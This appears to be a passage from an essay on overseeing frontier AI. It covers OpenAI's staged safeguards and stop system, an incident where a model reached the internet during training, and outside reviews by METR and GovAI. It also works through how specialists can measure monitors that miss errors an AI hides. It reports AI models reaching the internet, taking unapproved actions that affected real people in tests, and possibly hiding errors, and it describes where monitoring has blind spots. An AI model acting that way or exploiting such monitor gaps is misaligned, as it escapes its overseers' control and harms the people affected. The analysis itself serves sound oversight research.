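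OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) explains how the company combines both approaches. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document, describes how the balance changes over a model's life. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolating and monitoring models because it thinks alignment alone can't yet prevent harm. When employees start using a model for real work, the company relies more on alignment, monitoring, and software that blocks dangerous requests or actions. After public release, it adds investigations that combine AI agents with human review and can connect evidence from several accounts.

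If an AI may be hiding errors, its users shouldn't be the only reviewers. Most of what users know about its work comes from the AI, so their reports are useful mainly for finding errors it isn't hiding. The specialists who audit the system should have access to records the AI can't edit, and neither their pay nor their deadlines should depend on whether they approve its work.

An alarm should go to someone who can judge it and has no stake in the task. OpenAI sends different alarms to different people. If an employee's coding agent attempts something that looks risky, an automatic reviewer refers the action back to that employee. If monitoring detects that a research model has reached the internet, the system alerts security staff and stops the job. Referring the action to the employee makes sense when an agent they understand has made an honest mistake. Alerting security staff is closer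 to what AI control requires, because the person who started the job doesn't decide whether it continues.

Someone must also be able to stop a system quickly. On 20 September 2026, one of OpenAI's models gained limited internet access during training. According to 日本時事新聞, monitoring flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the job stopped only after two and a half hours. Almost nine tenths of the delay came after human review had begun. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

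OpenAI now has a central system, called Control Room, that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. It works on the computers that run the model, so researchers don't each have to write a stop function into their own programs. If Control Room fails, the output of frontier models in research also stops. But the system can't help while people are still deciding whether to give the order. It would make sense to let any one of several people on duty pause a job, and to require a fuller review before it restarts, because a needless pause wastes computing time, but some acts by a model that should have been paused can't be undone.

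### Reviewers from outside the company

Staff who review their own company's models may be under pressure to approve them. OpenAI has an internal Safety Advisory Group that can examine decisions at each stage, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board supervises the process. Any employee can propose that the company disclose an incident publicly, and the advisory group settles disagreements. Staff who have doubts can therefore object, but the people who decide still belong to the organisation.

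People with no role in a developer's oversight sometimes catch problems too. In a 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, a model's unapproved actions affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, and an outside software maintainer refused a harmful change from an agent, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Developers can't rely on outsiders to step in by chance, so some now invite specialists from other organisations to examine their evidence.

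METR, an independent group that assesses risks from advanced AI, has done several of these reviews. METR (2026) examined the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on automated research and found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but mainly because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release. It would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. An outside reviewer can therefore check both a conclusion and the argument for it.

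In a later review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reached a similar result on the risk that models might act against their developer's wishes. They gave METR's best guess that the risk was low, as Anthropic had concluded. They thought this was mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and gave less credit to safeguards or alignment training. This matters for planning because limited ability will protect people less as models improve. The reviewers also suspected that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

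That review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's report, and Anthropic could veto publication or remove passages. It removed nothing, and METR made only minor changes after Anthropic's feedback.

More access for reviewers doesn't always mean the public learns more. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR saw much confidential material about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic then removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and say which of them depended on removed material. Readers have to trust METR's judgment on those conclusions.

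Redaction was less of a problem in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a trial assessment of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. With a few stated exceptions, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions.

GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September 2026 research paper, proposes giving outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. They would examine how a developer monitors its agents, what those agents are allowed to do, and how well aligned its models are. GovAI recommends continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and a clear procedure for raising urgent concerns. Continuous access suits a system that may hide its errors, because a developer can prepare for an annual visit and a model may change several times between visits. However, evaluators who work inside a company for years may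 become reluctant to criticise it.

### Whether human review is too slow or too weak

Some people would object that the kind of review discussed so far is already out of date, because AI systems now do far more than anyone can read. OpenAI gave the example of 10,000 agents working together on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company scanned about 481 million transcripts for cases in which its models had got into outside systems during tests. A first program passed 9.2 million of them to Claude for closer review. One person would need almost 400 years of full-time work to read those 9.2 million at five minutes each.

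People are also often poor at catching hidden errors. Lay raters were poor at spotting deceptive messages, and doctors were poor at noticing that a diagnostic system was failing. If an AI hides its errors well, specialists might do little better than users.

People can be useful without reading every output, because they can measure how well automated monitors work and help correct them. Suppose a monitor reads all million outputs in the earlier example and flags 80% of the wrong ones and 0.3% of the correct ones. It would flag 800 wrong outputs and 2,997 correct ones, or 3,797 in total. The specialists could check every flag and would confirm 720 errors a day, compared with 22 from user reports alone.

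They would have 1,223 checks left for a random sample of outputs that the monitor passed. About one in 5,000 of those outputs is wrong, so the specialists would find six or seven of the monitor's misses in 30 days. From this they could estimate that it misses about 200 errors a day, although with so few cases the estimate could easily be off by 40%. The developer could also use the misses to identify what kinds of error to train the monitor to catch. User reports could help find more misses. If users notice errors independently of the monitor, then among the outputs it passed, those that users report will still be wrong about five times as often as those in a random sample.

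Anthropic's search shows why someone has to check which transcripts a monitor examines as well as how well it judges them. The first search used an AI agent to examine about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access, which Anthropic discovered in August while assembling files to share with METR. That set contained a fourth incident. Better judgment by the monitor would not have helped, because it never examined those transcripts. The wider search of 481 million transcripts found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

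Specialists can measure a monitor only against errors they recognise themselves. If they catch half of the hidden errors in the sample, their estimate of what the monitor misses will be half the true figure, unless they know their own hit rate and correct for it. They can measure that rate using realistic planted errors. It therefore seems better to give the sample to a few well-tested specialists with plenty of time than to many people who have to hurry. The specialists would also need to repeat the exercise after each major change to the model.
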